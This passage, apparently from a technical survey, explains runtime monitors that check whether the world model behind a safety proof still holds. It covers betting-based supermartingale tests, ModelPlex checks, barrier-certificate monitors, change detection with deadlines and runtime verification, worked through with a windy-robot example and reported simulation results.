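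Nobody knows the best θ in advance, so the monitor draws 300 parameter vectors at random and gives each to its own bettor. It raises the alarm when the average of the 300 wealths reaches 1/α. An average of test supermartingales is itself a test supermartingale, so the false-alarm bound still holds. At α = 5%, a bettor monitored alone would trigger the alarm at a wealth of 20, while the average reaches 20 at the latest when one bettor's wealth reaches 300 · 20 = 6,000. If the most successful bettor's wealth grows at a steady exponential rate, the alarm takes at most ln 6,000 / ln 20 ≈ 2.9 times as long as it would with that bettor alone.

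For the exact mixture, which averages over all parameter vectors with Gaussian weights, Kurečka and colleagues prove a bound against *every* fixed vector θ*. After T steps on any run,

log-wealth of the mixture ≥ log-wealth of θ* − ‖θ*‖²/(2σ²) − d · log(1 + 2BTσ) − d/2,

where d is the number of features, B bounds their size and σ is the spread of the Gaussian weights. The shortfall, called *regret*, grows only with the logarithm of T. The wealth of a winning bettor grows exponentially, so her log-wealth grows in proportion to T and eventually dwarfs the shortfall.

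The thirteen-cell line with 90% left moves shows how much the designs differ. These are the approximate average numbers of steps to the alarm at α = 5%:

| Monitor | With the best fixed parameters | While learning them |
|---|---|---|
| Reference bettor who knows the wind | 130 | – |
| Mixture, using positions | 175 | 350 |
| Scoring rule (Brier) | 650 | 1,200 |
| Transition-wise | – | 2,100 |

The mixture does well because the designer included position among the features, and the wind happens to act along it. A list of features reflects the designer's idea of how the model might be wrong.

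### How the monitors compared in simulation

Kurečka and colleagues tested these designs on 23 environments (18 benchmark Markov chains and five gridworlds). Each of their 925 cases combines an environment, a way of corrupting its probabilities (or none), and a plain or robust model. They simulated 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each case. In each of the 148 cases where the model was right, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm.

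The miss rates quoted earlier come from these experiments: 5.0% for the mixture monitor, 15.8% for the scoring-rule monitor and 21.5% for the transition-wise monitor. The mixture monitor raised its alarm earlier than the scoring-rule monitor on 35.3% of the runs and later on 11.6%. It raised its alarm earlier than the transition-wise monitor on 20.4% of the runs and later on 12.0%. The transition-wise monitor was competitive mainly on small models and on models whose states the system revisits often.

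However, these percentages cover only the 210,221 runs in which the reference monitor raised an alarm. The model was wrong in 777 cases (233,100 runs), and the reference monitor missed about a tenth of those runs within 10,000 steps. If the mixture monitor also missed the runs that the reference monitor missed, it missed about 14% of all runs with a wrong model.

In the gridworlds, the mixture monitor with position features detected nearly twice as many wrong models as the version without them, three times as many as the scoring-rule monitor, and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. The original test of Sethi and colleagues detected none, which is expected given how much evidence it requires.

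The comparison has some limits. The corruptions were artificial, and Kurečka and colleagues had to adapt the rival monitors to robust models themselves, since neither Fields and colleagues nor Henzinger and colleagues designed theirs for such models. All the gridworld errors came from a steady wind, the kind of error that position features capture best.

### What is proved about the alarm

The bound on false alarms requires only that every bet is fair. It holds for any features and any learning method, and the environment need not be ergodic or even Markovian.

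The guarantees on detection are much weaker. For the exact mixture, Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some fixed θ gains log-wealth at a rate of at least g, then the alarm time divided by log(1/α)/g is at most 1 in the limit as α goes to zero. If no θ in the family gains, as happens when errors cancel in the score, the theorem guarantees nothing. Even when one does gain, the theorem gives no value for the error sum's missed-detection term m(d) at α = 5% and a particular deadline.

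An average alarm time can't replace m(d), because alarm times vary widely. In our example of the robot in a steady wind, with a bettor who knows the wind and places the best bet against the band, a standard approximation gives no alarm after 141 moves in more than a third of runs. About 9% have none after 300 moves, and about 2% have none after 500.

The only general result about speed that applies at a fixed α is a lower limit. Sethi and colleagues prove that the expected alarm time of any valid test is at least log(1/α) divided by the divergence between the true chain and the closest admissible one, minus a constant that does not depend on α. For our robot, whose attempts are independent, the constant is zero. So no monitor of the band with α = 5% can detect this wind in fewer than about 141 moves on average. Even at α = 20%, the minimum is about 76.

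## Monitoring the conditions the proof relies on

The betting monitors described so far test the whole world model, but a proof rarely depends on all of it. The robot's bound of 0.000017 assumes that one move in four slips, and it would also hold if fewer did. A wind that pushes the robot away from the drop therefore makes the world model wrong but leaves the bound true, and a good monitor of the plain model would still eventually raise an alarm. The alternative is to work out which facts about the environment the proof depends on and test only those.

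### A check for every control cycle

This is easiest when the model contains no probabilities. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work with models that combine a controller's decisions with differential equations for the physics. Such a model specifies what can happen, without saying how likely it is. A safety proof shows that nothing the model allows leads to harm. It usually relies on an *inductive invariant*, which is a condition J on the state with three properties:

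1. J holds in every permitted starting state.
2. If J holds before a control cycle and the cycle goes as the model allows, J holds after it.
3. Every state in which J holds is safe.

For a car, J might be that the distance to the next car is at least the stopping distance. The first and third properties are pure mathematics. Only the second depends on how the real car behaves, so the monitor checks whether the model allows the car's behavior in each cycle.

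ModelPlex takes two successive measurements and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first measured state to the second. For example, if a quantity x changes at the rate x² + x in the model, a reading of 2 can be followed by 3 but not by anything below 2. Searching for a suitable run while the car is moving would take too long, so a theorem prover turns the question into an arithmetic formula beforehand and proves the formula correct. The onboard computer then only has to insert the measured values. The formula has to preserve the dynamics that matter to the proof, but not necessarily the exact trajectories.

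If J held at the first measurement and the check succeeds, J also holds at the second. In the words of *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, the new state "inherits the safety proof". If J held at the start of the run and every check since then has succeeded, the car is safe now and will stay safe for as long as it keeps behaving as the model allows. If the model is right and the measurements are exact, every check succeeds, so the false-alarm level α is zero.

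*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex, an older design that uses a monitor in a similar way. ModelPlex derives its monitors from the proved model and proves that they are correct. The monitors test the physics as well as the controller's commands. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the software that runs on the machine and tested the result on commercially available robots. The match between the physical environment and the model remains unproved, and the monitors check it during operation.

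### What the fallback has to satisfy

Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 theorems about the fallback require it to choose only actions that the proved controller could have chosen in the same state. If the fallback replaces a rejected command in time, J still holds at the end of the cycle, provided the physics follows the model during that cycle.

If the physics departs from the model, the guarantee is much weaker. The theorem for this case assumes that the fallback starts from the last state that passed the check and, again, that the physics follows the model from then on. A real car meets neither condition, because it has left that state by the time the measurements reveal the departure, and the alarm has just shown that the physics does not follow the model. In terms of the error sum, ModelPlex achieves α = 0 and detects a visible departure within one cycle, but when the physics departs from the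 model, it gives no value for β, the probability that the fallback fails.

### Imprecise motors and sensors

To allow for imprecise motors, Mitsch and Platzer add a disturbance of limited size to the model. The monitor then checks whether a disturbance within that limit could explain what happened.

Sensors need more care because the invariant J concerns the true state, which can't be measured exactly. Mitsch and Platzer assume that a reading is never off by more than a known amount Δ. Before deployment, they prove that the controller preserves J for *every* true value within Δ of the reading. During operation, the monitor only checks whether *some* true values near the two readings fit the model. Together, the proof and the check ensure that J holds for the true value. The argument fails if a sensor errs by more than Δ.

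Comparing only two readings at a time can also miss slow changes. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft must avoid an intruder whose speed the model treats as constant. The intruder's speed is 0.5 and each reading can be off by up to Δ = 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. When the speed starts to drift at step 6, the monitor accepts the readings at steps 6 and 7 and raises the alarm only at step 8, when the change between consecutive readings exceeds 0.2. In general, after n successful checks the true value can differ from the model's prediction by as much as 2Δ(n + 1). After 20 checks, that is 4.2, more than eight times the intruder's speed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also describe a monitor that keeps a running interval for the true value and narrows it with each reading, which detects the drift earlier.

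### Certificates for systems with chance

When the model contains probabilities, one surprising step proves nothing. The robot's model predicts that a quarter of all moves slip, so a slip is compatible with it, and so are five in a row. Proofs about such systems often use a *certificate*, a function of the state whose expected value does not rise under the model. One kind is the *barrier certificate*, which Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, define as a function V with three properties:

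1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every harmful state.
3. From every state x that is not harmful, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x).

If V has these properties, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state from the starting state x₀ is at most V(x₀). If we freeze the process when harm occurs, the ratio of V to its starting value starts at 1, is never negative and cannot grow on average, so it is a test supermartingale. Harm would take V to at least 1 and the ratio to at least 1/V(x₀). By Ville's inequality, which also limits a monitor's false alarms, the probability of this is at most V(x₀).

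For the robot on the endless line, let k be the number of cells between it and the drop. Then V = (1/3)ᵏ is a barrier certificate. It equals 1 at the drop, a slip multiplies it by 3, and a successful move divides it by 3. The expected factor is 0.25 · 3 + 0.75 · ⅓ = 1, so V does not rise on average. At the start, k is 10, so V equals the ε of the original proof.

For a general slip probability q, the expected factor is 3q + (1 − q)/3, which is at most 1 exactly when q ≤ 0.25. The proof makes no other assumption about the environment, so the slip probability can differ from cell to cell or change during the run, as long as it never exceeds 0.25.

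The condition has no tolerance for a higher slip probability, since 26% already violates it. The designer can add tolerance by choosing a certificate that falls less steeply with distance. With V = (7/13)ᵏ, the expected value does not rise for slip probabilities up to 35%. However, the bound on the probability of harm rises from 0.000017 to about 0.002, the same as for the robust model with the band from 0.65 to 0.85.

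### Betting on rises in the certificate

The third property is the only one the environment can violate, and two groups published monitors for it in October 2026. The monitor by Cao and colleagues multiplies the bettor's wealth after each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in V and λ is a stake she chose before the step. If the third property holds, δ is at most zero on average, so the bet is fair. V can fall by at most its current value, and the stake is at most 1/V, so her wealth never becomes negative.

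For the robot, we can write the stake as c/V, with c between 0 and 1. A slip then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + 2c, and a successful move multiplies it by 1 − 2c/3. In the usual wind, where the robot slips on 45% of its moves, her wealth grows fastest at c = 0.4. She then reaches the alarm threshold of 20 after about 32 moves, as quickly as she would with the best bet against the plain model. If the wind blows the other way, every positive stake loses money on average.

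To choose the stake without knowing the wind, Cao and colleagues add up the recent changes in V and divide by the sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight. If the weighted sum is negative, the bettor stakes nothing. Without the weights, the sum would equal the present value of V minus its starting value, so a long early fall would hide a later rise.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of certificates, including ones that prove a system will reach a target. Such certificates often have to fall by a minimum amount on average. The monitor takes the observed change in the certificate, subtracts the change the proof allows, and divides the result by a bound on the largest possible loss. This score is never below −1, and its mean is at most zero while the condition holds. A bettor with a stake λ between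 0 and 1 multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ · score.

The paper's example is a robot that starts at a distance of 10 from its target and climbs a hill on the way. In the model, each step takes it 0.01 closer or, with probability ¼, makes it slip back by 0.01. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. A forward step scores −¼ and a slip scores +¾, so the mean score is zero if the model is right. In the real environment, the slope makes slips more likely between distances 7 and 3, and most likely at 5. If the slip probability there is 0.1 higher than in the model, for example, the mean score is 0.1.

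The method of Giacobbe and colleagues needs an observed state and a bound on how far each score can fall. The monitor must be able to compute this bound before the step, and a lower limit on the certificate and an upper limit on its allowed change are enough to do so. The monitor does not need to know the true dynamics. With probability at least 1 − α, it raises no alarm before the certificate's condition first fails. This guarantee covers a model that is correct for a thousand steps and then becomes wrong.

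Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a bound on missed detections at a fixed α, which the asymptotic theorems about monitors of the whole model do not provide. Suppose that the mean score stays at or above some value s, no score exceeds 1, and a bettor who holds a share ρ of the starting capital always stakes s/2. Then the probability that no alarm has come after N steps is at most γ if

N ≥ (8/s²) · log(1/(αργ)).

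This is a cautious value for the term m(d) in the error sum. With s = 0.1, α = γ = 5% and all the capital on the right bettor, N is about 4,800. If the slope adds at most 0.1 to the slip probability, the hill robot gets past the slope in about 1,000 steps, so the bound does not guarantee an alarm before it leaves the slope.

### Faults that show only in certain places

On the hill, the certificate's condition fails only in one region, and the rest of the journey can drown out the evidence. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore compare three ways of predicting the next score. One weights all remembered scores equally, another favours recent scores, and a third favours scores from nearby states. These are the results for six changed environments, with 50 runs each and α = 5%:

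| Change after deployment | Steps that violate the condition | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, recent scores | Alarms, nearby states (median delay in steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
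| Standard linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Standard linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails in some regions but holds on average over the run. The same kind of cancellation affected the scoring-rule monitor. Looking at nearby states largely solves the problem for the building but does not help with the slightly weakened controller, which violates the condition at every step, by too little to stand out from the noise. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested 16 pairs of learned controllers and certificates in modified environments. The monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of the runs, compared with about 11% for each of the others.

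An alarm from either group's monitor means that the proof no longer has support, but it doesn't predict harm. Cao and colleagues simulated an oscillator and disturbed it from step 100. Their monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the oscillator never left the safe region. The opposite error is more serious. Cao and colleagues point out that a system can head towards an unsafe region without triggering an alarm, as long as the changes in V remain statistically compatible with the certificate. Both papers bound the probability of a false alarm but not the probability of harm. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the fallback to future work.

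### Stopping a robot arm

Cao and colleagues measured what happens when an alarm stops the machine. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. They counted it as harm if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

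The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. None of the 30 runs without a fault triggered an alarm. In most of the remaining accidents, the alarm came too late. With the strongest push or the largest rotations, the arm sometimes left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (just under two seconds), before the bettor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

The result also depends on a monitor that raises alarms readily. The nominal false-alarm level was 10%, but the monitor used a lower threshold early in the run, which raises the proved bound on false alarms to about 27%. With a constant threshold, which keeps the bound at 10%, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the faulty runs. With a higher threshold early in the run, it left in 65. The certificates were also unproved. Cao and colleagues trained them as neural networks, one for each task, on 20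 runs without faults. The experiment therefore shows that a certificate monitor can prevent accidents, but it does not test a proof combined with a monitor.

### An alarm that never comes after the harm

The certificate also allows a much simpler monitor that tracks the value of V. The following result is derived from the definitions above and is not a published theorem. Let V be a barrier certificate that is at most ε at the start, and let α be a chosen false-alarm level greater than ε. The monitor raises the alarm as soon as V ≥ ε/α.

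1. *If the certificate's condition holds, the probability of an alarm is at most α.* V divided by its starting value is then a test supermartingale, and it has to reach at least 1/α before V can reach ε/α. Ville's inequality gives the bound.
2. *In every environment, the alarm comes no later than the harm.* Harm means V ≥ 1, and ε/α is less than 1. So V has reached the threshold by the time harm occurs, whatever the true probabilities are.

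The robot starts on cell 0, and the drop is cell 10. V triples with each cell the robot moves to the right. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds once V has grown by a factor of 20. This first happens on cell 3, seven cells from the drop, where V has grown by a factor of 27. If the model is right, the probability that the robot ever reaches cell 3 is 1/27, or 3.7%. In the wind, it reaches cell 3 in about 55% of runs. The other 45% have no alarm but also no accident, because the robot cannot reach cell 10 without crossing cell 3.

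For this to prevent harm, three more conditions have to hold:

- The monitor must observe the state, because it has to compute V. An error in the measured position could place the robot on cell 2 when it is already at the drop.
- The system must not jump from below the threshold to harm between two observations. The robot moves one cell at a time, so this holds unless something carries it straight over the drop.
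- The fallback must work from the states in which the alarm comes, and in the actual environment. If the robot simply carried on from cell 3 in the wind, it would go over the drop with probability 25%.

If the first two conditions hold and the fallback fails with probability at most β, then the probability of harm is at most β, whether or not the world model is right. If the certificate's condition also holds, the probability of harm is at most αβ. The terms for harm before the alarm and for missed detections disappear because the system has to cross the threshold before any accident can happen.

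The monitor raises an alarm when the robot reaches cell 3, but the second part of the result would hold for an alarm anywhere between the start and the drop. The proof shows how rarely the robot will trigger the alarm if the model is right. In a system with a hundred variables, the certificate also determines where to put the alarm. Lowering α to 0.1% moves the alarm to cell 7 and leaves only three cells for the fallback. Keeping α at 5% but using the more tolerant certificate (7/13)ᵏ puts the alarm at cell 5.

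Cao and colleagues use the same rule as a baseline, which they call *direct barrier monitoring*. It raises the alarm when V reaches its starting value divided by α, which they show is equivalent to betting with the largest permitted stake, c = 1. For most starting states, it is worse than their adaptive monitor at detecting invalid certificates. With a constant threshold and α = 5%, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states in the disturbed oscillator, compared with 18% for direct monitoring. In a system with a faulty learned certificate, the figures were 79% and 24%.

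For example, when c = 1 in the robot case, a slip triples the bettor's wealth and a successful move cuts it to a third. Most moves succeed even in the wind, so her wealth tends to shrink as the robot drifts away from the drop. The direct monitor is therefore a poor test for wind, although the robot never reaches the drop without an alarm. The monitor's guarantee also requires α to be greater than ε. If V starts above α, the threshold is above 1, and harm can occur without an alarm.

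Learned certificates can also violate the condition about jumps. Cao and colleagues set V to 1 outside the safe region by definition. They train the network to approach 1 near the edge, but nothing guarantees that it does. V could therefore be tiny one step before the accident, and the alarm would go off only when the harm occurred.

An engineer can combine the two kinds of monitor by giving half of the starting capital to the bettor with c = 1 and half to one that is better at detecting wind, then raising the alarm when their combined wealth reaches 1/α. The false-alarm level is still α. The first bettor's half alone triggers the alarm once V reaches 2ε/α, which for the robot is at cell 4 instead of cell 3. A second bettor with c = 0.4 detects the wind after about 39 moves instead of 32.

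## How much harm can happen before the alarm

The monitor that tracks the certificate's value always raises an alarm before harm occurs, provided it observes the state and the system cannot jump straight to harm. A monitor that relies on statistical evidence cannot guarantee this, because the robot keeps moving while the evidence accumulates. Two terms of the error sum depend on how soon the alarm comes: h(d), the probability that harm occurs before an alarm and within d steps of the model's failure, and m(d), the probability that no alarm has come within those d steps.

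### What sets the delay

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true distribution q to a modelled distribution p is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)),

summed over all outcomes x. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. No fair bet can gain log-wealth faster than the divergence from the truth to the nearest admissible distribution. To see why, let e(x) be the payoffs of any fair bet and p any admissible distribution. The bettor's average gain per step is

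Σ q(x) · log e(x) = D(q‖p) + Σ q(x) · log(e(x)p(x)/q(x)).

An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the last sum is at most log Σ p(x)e(x). The bet is fair, so this logarithm is at most zero.

The alarm sounds when log-wealth reaches log(1/α), so the average delay is about log(1/α) divided by the gain per step. In our usual wind, the gain per step is the divergence, which is 0.094 from the plain model and 0.021 from the band, so at α = 5% the delays are about 32 and 141 moves. When the gap is small, the divergence is roughly proportional to its square, so halving the gap makes the delay about four times as long.

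### Runs that end in harm are not average runs

In the wind, the robot reaches the drop in 13.4% of runs. In those runs it moves as if it slipped with probability 0.55 instead of 0.45, so it moves a tenth of a cell closer to the drop per move on average and covers the ten cells in about 100 moves. The monitor of the band looks useless here because its average delay is 141 moves.

However, the 141 is an average over all runs, and the robot reaches the drop only in runs with unusually many slips, which also increase the bettor's wealth. The following calculation uses only elementary counting and does not come from the literature. It assumes that the wind blows from the first move and that the bettor uses the best bet for this wind, which multiplies her wealth by 9/7 after a slip and by 11/13 after a success.

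One slip and one success together leave the robot where it was and multiply her wealth by 99/91, or about 1.088. Her wealth therefore depends only on the robot's cell k and the number s of successful moves so far:

W = (9/7)ᵏ · (99/91)ˢ.

To reach the drop on cell 10, the robot must first stand on cell 9, where the first factor is 9.6. There are two cases:

1. The robot has made at least nine successful moves, so it reaches the drop after 28 moves or more. Her wealth on cell 9 is then above 20, and the alarm has already come.
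2. It has made at most eight, so it reaches the drop within 26 moves. Her wealth before the fall is never more than 9.6 · 1.088⁸ ≈ 18.8, and no alarm has come.

It remains to find the probability of reaching the drop within 26 moves. The probability of reaching it for the first time after exactly n = 10 + 2s moves is

(10/n) · C(n, s) · 0.45¹⁰⁺ˢ · 0.55ˢ.

Here C(n, s) counts the ways to place s successes among n moves, and 10/n is the share of those orders in which the robot does not reach the drop before the last move. Adding this up for s from 0 to 8 gives 1.7%. So the alarm sounds in time in 87% of the runs that would otherwise end at the drop, even though the alarm's average delay is longer than those runs.

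If the bettor always places the best bet for the actual wind, other steady winds are not much worse. The figure peaks at about 2.2%, when the slip probability is near 0.43. In lighter winds the alarm is slower, but the robot rarely reaches the drop. In stronger winds the bettor wins more from each slip, so the alarm comes sooner.

The false-alarm level matters much more than the average delay suggests:

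| α | Wealth needed | Average delay (moves) | Runs that reach the drop no later than the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 109 | 0.03% |
| 5% | 20 | 141 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 217 | 6.5% |

At α = 10%, the robot reaches cell 9 before the alarm goes off only if it slips ten times in a row. Any other route to cell 9 raises the bettor's wealth above 10, which triggers the alarm.

The bet that raises the alarm fastest on average is not the safest. Runs that end in harm have more slips, as if the wind were stronger, so the bettor could instead bet on a slip probability of 0.55. A slip then multiplies her wealth by 0.55/0.35 ≈ 1.57 and a success multiplies it by 0.45/0.65 ≈ 0.69. In the actual wind, her wealth barely grows on average, and the alarm takes about 2,600 moves. But seven more slips than successes are enough to bring her wealth above 20, so the robot can never get past cell 7 without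 an alarm, and the probability of harm before the alarm is zero. If the monitor splits its capital equally between the two bettors, the average delay is at most about 174 moves and the alarm still comes by cell 9.

An alarm on cell 9 helps only if the fallback can stop the robot immediately. With the fastest bet at α = 5%, the robot reaches cell 7 before the alarm in 12% of runs. If the fallback always works from further away but is useless from cell 7 onwards, 6.8% of runs end at the drop instead of 1.7%. β, the bound on harm after the fallback takes over, should include this difference.

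The result also depends on the harm coming from the same events that pay the bettor. If the wind had a one in a thousand chance of tipping the robot over at each move, without any earlier sign, every move before the alarm would carry that risk, and about 13% of robots would tip over before the alarm.

### What learning the bet adds

A real bettor does not know the wind and has to learn it, so her alarm comes later. Kurečka and colleagues point out that if the best fixed bettor gains g per step, a regret (shortfall in log-wealth) of R delays the learner's alarm by about R/g steps. On the thirteen-cell line, learning doubled the delay of their position-based monitor from 175 steps to 350. Without learning, log-wealth grew by 3.0/175 ≈ 0.017 per step, so the extra 175 steps correspond to a regret of about 3.0, the same log-wealth needed to raise the alarm.

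Suppose the learner on our endless line never falls more than 3.0 behind the bettor who knows the wind. Then the learner's monitor raises the alarm by the time the other bettor would have a wealth of 400. The average delay is at most about 282 moves, and up to 8.9% of runs reach the drop before the alarm.

The proved limit on regret is much weaker than this. For two features of size at most 1, a spread of σ = 1 and 500 moves, the formula of Kurečka and colleagues allows a regret of at least 14.8, or about 700 extra moves. A guarantee based on that number would rule out almost none of the 13.4%.

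### Average delay and missed deadlines

The statistical theory of *change detection* deals with a distribution that changes at an unknown time ν. Write N for the time of the alarm. The classical criteria all concern the average delay, but they treat ν differently, as Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, explain:

- Shiryaev's criterion is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to each possible time of change and averages the delay over them.
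- Lorden's criterion takes the worst time of change and the worst possible history before it.
- Pollak's criterion also takes the worst time of change, but averages over the histories in which no alarm has come yet.

An average counts late alarms as successes, which is inappropriate when a late alarm is useless. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) describes applications where a change detected after a fixed time-to-alert counts as missed. Aircraft navigation is one such application. Its performance standards specify the time-to-alert, the worst-case probability of a missed detection and the worst-case probability of a false alarm during a given period, according to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021).

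For a deadline of w steps, *Infinite Factorial Linear Dynamical Systems for Transient Signal Detection* (2025) writes the quantity to minimise as

sup over ν of P_ν(N ≥ ν + w | N ≥ ν),

subject to a limit on false alarms within any window of a given length. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) states the same aim from the other side, as maximising the worst-case probability of an alarm before the deadline.

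With w = d, this bounds m(d) as long as the time of the failure does not depend on what the robot has done. If it does, for example because the wind rises just when the robot comes near the drop, the bound must also hold for the worst history. Tajer and Heydari define a version of the deadline criterion with this stronger requirement.

The classical criteria bound m(d) only loosely. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a delay longer than d is at most the average delay divided by d. A formula in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a proven upper bound of 239 moves on the robot's average delay. For a deadline of 500 moves, this only shows that m(d) is at most 48%, while the true value is about 2%. Shiryaev's criterion also averages over assumed probabilities for when the change happens, so it does not cover the worst possible change time.

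None of these criteria gives h(d), because none of them describes what the system does between the change and the alarm. Finding h(d) requires analyzing the evidence and the physical process together, as in the count of the robot's paths above. A deadline of nine moves makes h(d) zero there, because the drop is ten cells away. But m(9) is then at least 52% for every valid monitor with α = 5%. Any particular sequence of nine moves is at most (9/7)⁹ ≈ 9.6 times as likely in the wind as at the edge of the band, so such a monitor raises an alarm within nine moves with probability at most 9.6 · 5% = 48%. With the fastest bet, a very late deadline is better, because h(d) stops growing after 26 moves while m(d) goes to zero, and their sum approaches 1.7%.

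Tajer and Heydari also study which monitor is best for a given deadline when both distributions are known. If the alarm must come on the first observation after the change, the best rule uses only the latest observation. For longer windows, the best rule under their average criterion combines the evidence for every possible time of change within the window, and its threshold depends on the recent observations. A constant threshold is nearly optimal in the worst case if the window grows beyond log(L)/D, where L is the required average time to a false alarm. For the robot, log(L)/D is about 326 moves when L is 1,000 moves.

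### When the model fails late

In these calculations, the wind blows from the first move. Suppose instead that the model is right for 1,000 moves and then the wind rises. During those 1,000 moves the robot slips only a quarter of the time, and the bettor with the fastest bet loses 0.062 of log-wealth per move on average. When the wind rises, she has about 10⁻²⁷ of her starting capital. She then needs about 2,900 windy moves to get back to where she started, and another 141 to raise the alarm.

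No choice of bet avoids this, because by Jensen's inequality the average log payoff of a fair bet is at most zero while the model is right, and it is zero only if the bettor does not bet. A learner who does not bet while her estimate lies inside the band keeps her capital, but she can be slow to respond to a change. If her estimate is the overall share of slips, it is 25% when the wind rises and takes another 1,000 moves to leave the band. Our robot would be some 610 cells from the drop by then, but a robot that patrols beside the drop would not have that margin.

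Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bettor with one unit of money at every step. When the wind rises, one bettor has only just started and has no losses to recover. The monitor only needs to track the bettors' total wealth. If M is the total before the new bettor joins and L is the payoff of the latest bet, the new total is L · (M + 1). The monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold c. If the model is right, then whatever rule decides when to stop, the expected total at that point is at most the expected number of steps taken. A quantity with this property is called an *e-detector*. Another e-detector tracks only the richest bettor's wealth.

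The total is at least c when the alarm sounds, so the definition guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps. For c = 20, the limit of 239 moves on the average delay also holds no matter when the change happens, provided the observations after it are independent and follow one fixed distribution.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the scoring margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They required an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm and assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014.

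Restarting the bettors gives a much weaker guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of 20, a single bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas restarted bettors are guaranteed only to take at least 20 moves on average to raise their first. Stopping the same argument after n moves shows that the probability of a false alarm by then is at most n/c, where c is the threshold. Keeping this bound at 5% over 10,000 moves requires a threshold of 200,000, which raises the delay from 141 to about 575 moves.

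Shin and colleagues mention an alternative for runs with no fixed end. If the bettors' starting amounts add up to at most 1, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below α, but the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens. For example, the bettor who starts at step j could receive 1/(j(j+1)). The delay is then up to about 790 moves if the wind rises after 1,000 moves, and up to about 1,440 if it rises after a million.

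For safety alone, the constant threshold may still be the better choice. In an endless run it will almost certainly cause a false alarm eventually, so the term αβ in the error sum becomes β. If the fallback is reliable, this means a lot of lost work but little added risk.

### Detection within a fixed number of steps

For some systems, an engineer can prove that m(d) is zero. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) uses models that limit the size of every disturbance and measurement error but assign no probabilities. The system may switch between modes, such as a pump being on or off, and each mode has its own linear equations. A second model of the same kind describes the fault. The fault is *T-detectable* if no sequence of T inputs and measurements is possible under both models.

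A vehicle might travel between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per step when healthy, and between 0.6 and 0.8 with a damaged motor. Each position reading can be off by half a metre, so a distance measured from two readings can be off by one metre. After T steps, a healthy vehicle has a measured distance of at least 0.9T − 1, and a damaged one has at most 0.8T + 1. These ranges no longer overlap once T exceeds 20, so the damage is certain to show within 21 steps.

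Before deployment, a computer searches for a sequence of T measurements that fits both the normal model and the fault model, increasing T until no such sequence exists. During operation, the monitor checks at each step whether the last T measurements fit the normal model, and raises an alarm if they don't. If the normal model is right, they always fit, so there are no false alarms. If the fault occurs and persists, the alarm comes within T steps. The engineer can work out whether the faulty system could cause harm in that time. If it can't, h(T) and m(T) are both zero for this fault. Faults that nobody has modelled may still trigger an alarm, but with no guaranteed time limit.

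Often no finite T exists. In Harirchi and Ozay's example, a heating valve can no longer close completely, but the faulty system behaves exactly like a healthy one as long as the controller never tries to close the valve. They therefore also define a weaker property that covers only runs in which the fault can affect the system's behavior, such as runs in which the controller tries to close the valve a certain number of times. For a single mode with n state variables and no noise or inputs, they prove that checking T = 2n + 1 is enough. If some sequence of that length fits both models, no larger T will work.

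The wind in our robot example is not T-detectable for any T, because every sequence of slips and successes is possible with or without wind, and only the probabilities differ.

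## Which assumptions a monitor can check at all

A monitor of the slip rate can only collect statistical evidence. World models also contain assumptions that a single observation can refute, and others that no amount of observation can refute. *Runtime verification* is the field that studies what a monitor can find out about a running system. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as a lightweight complement to model checking, one that analyzes what the system actually does instead of exploring a complete model beforehand.

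### Verdicts from a finite record

*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) describes the standard setting, in which a run is an infinite sequence of observations and a property is a set of runs. The monitor reads the run one observation at a time. It gives a positive verdict as soon as every possible continuation has the property, and a negative verdict as soon as none does. Pnueli and Zaks (2006) call a property monitorable if, whatever the observations so far, some finite continuation leads to a verdict.

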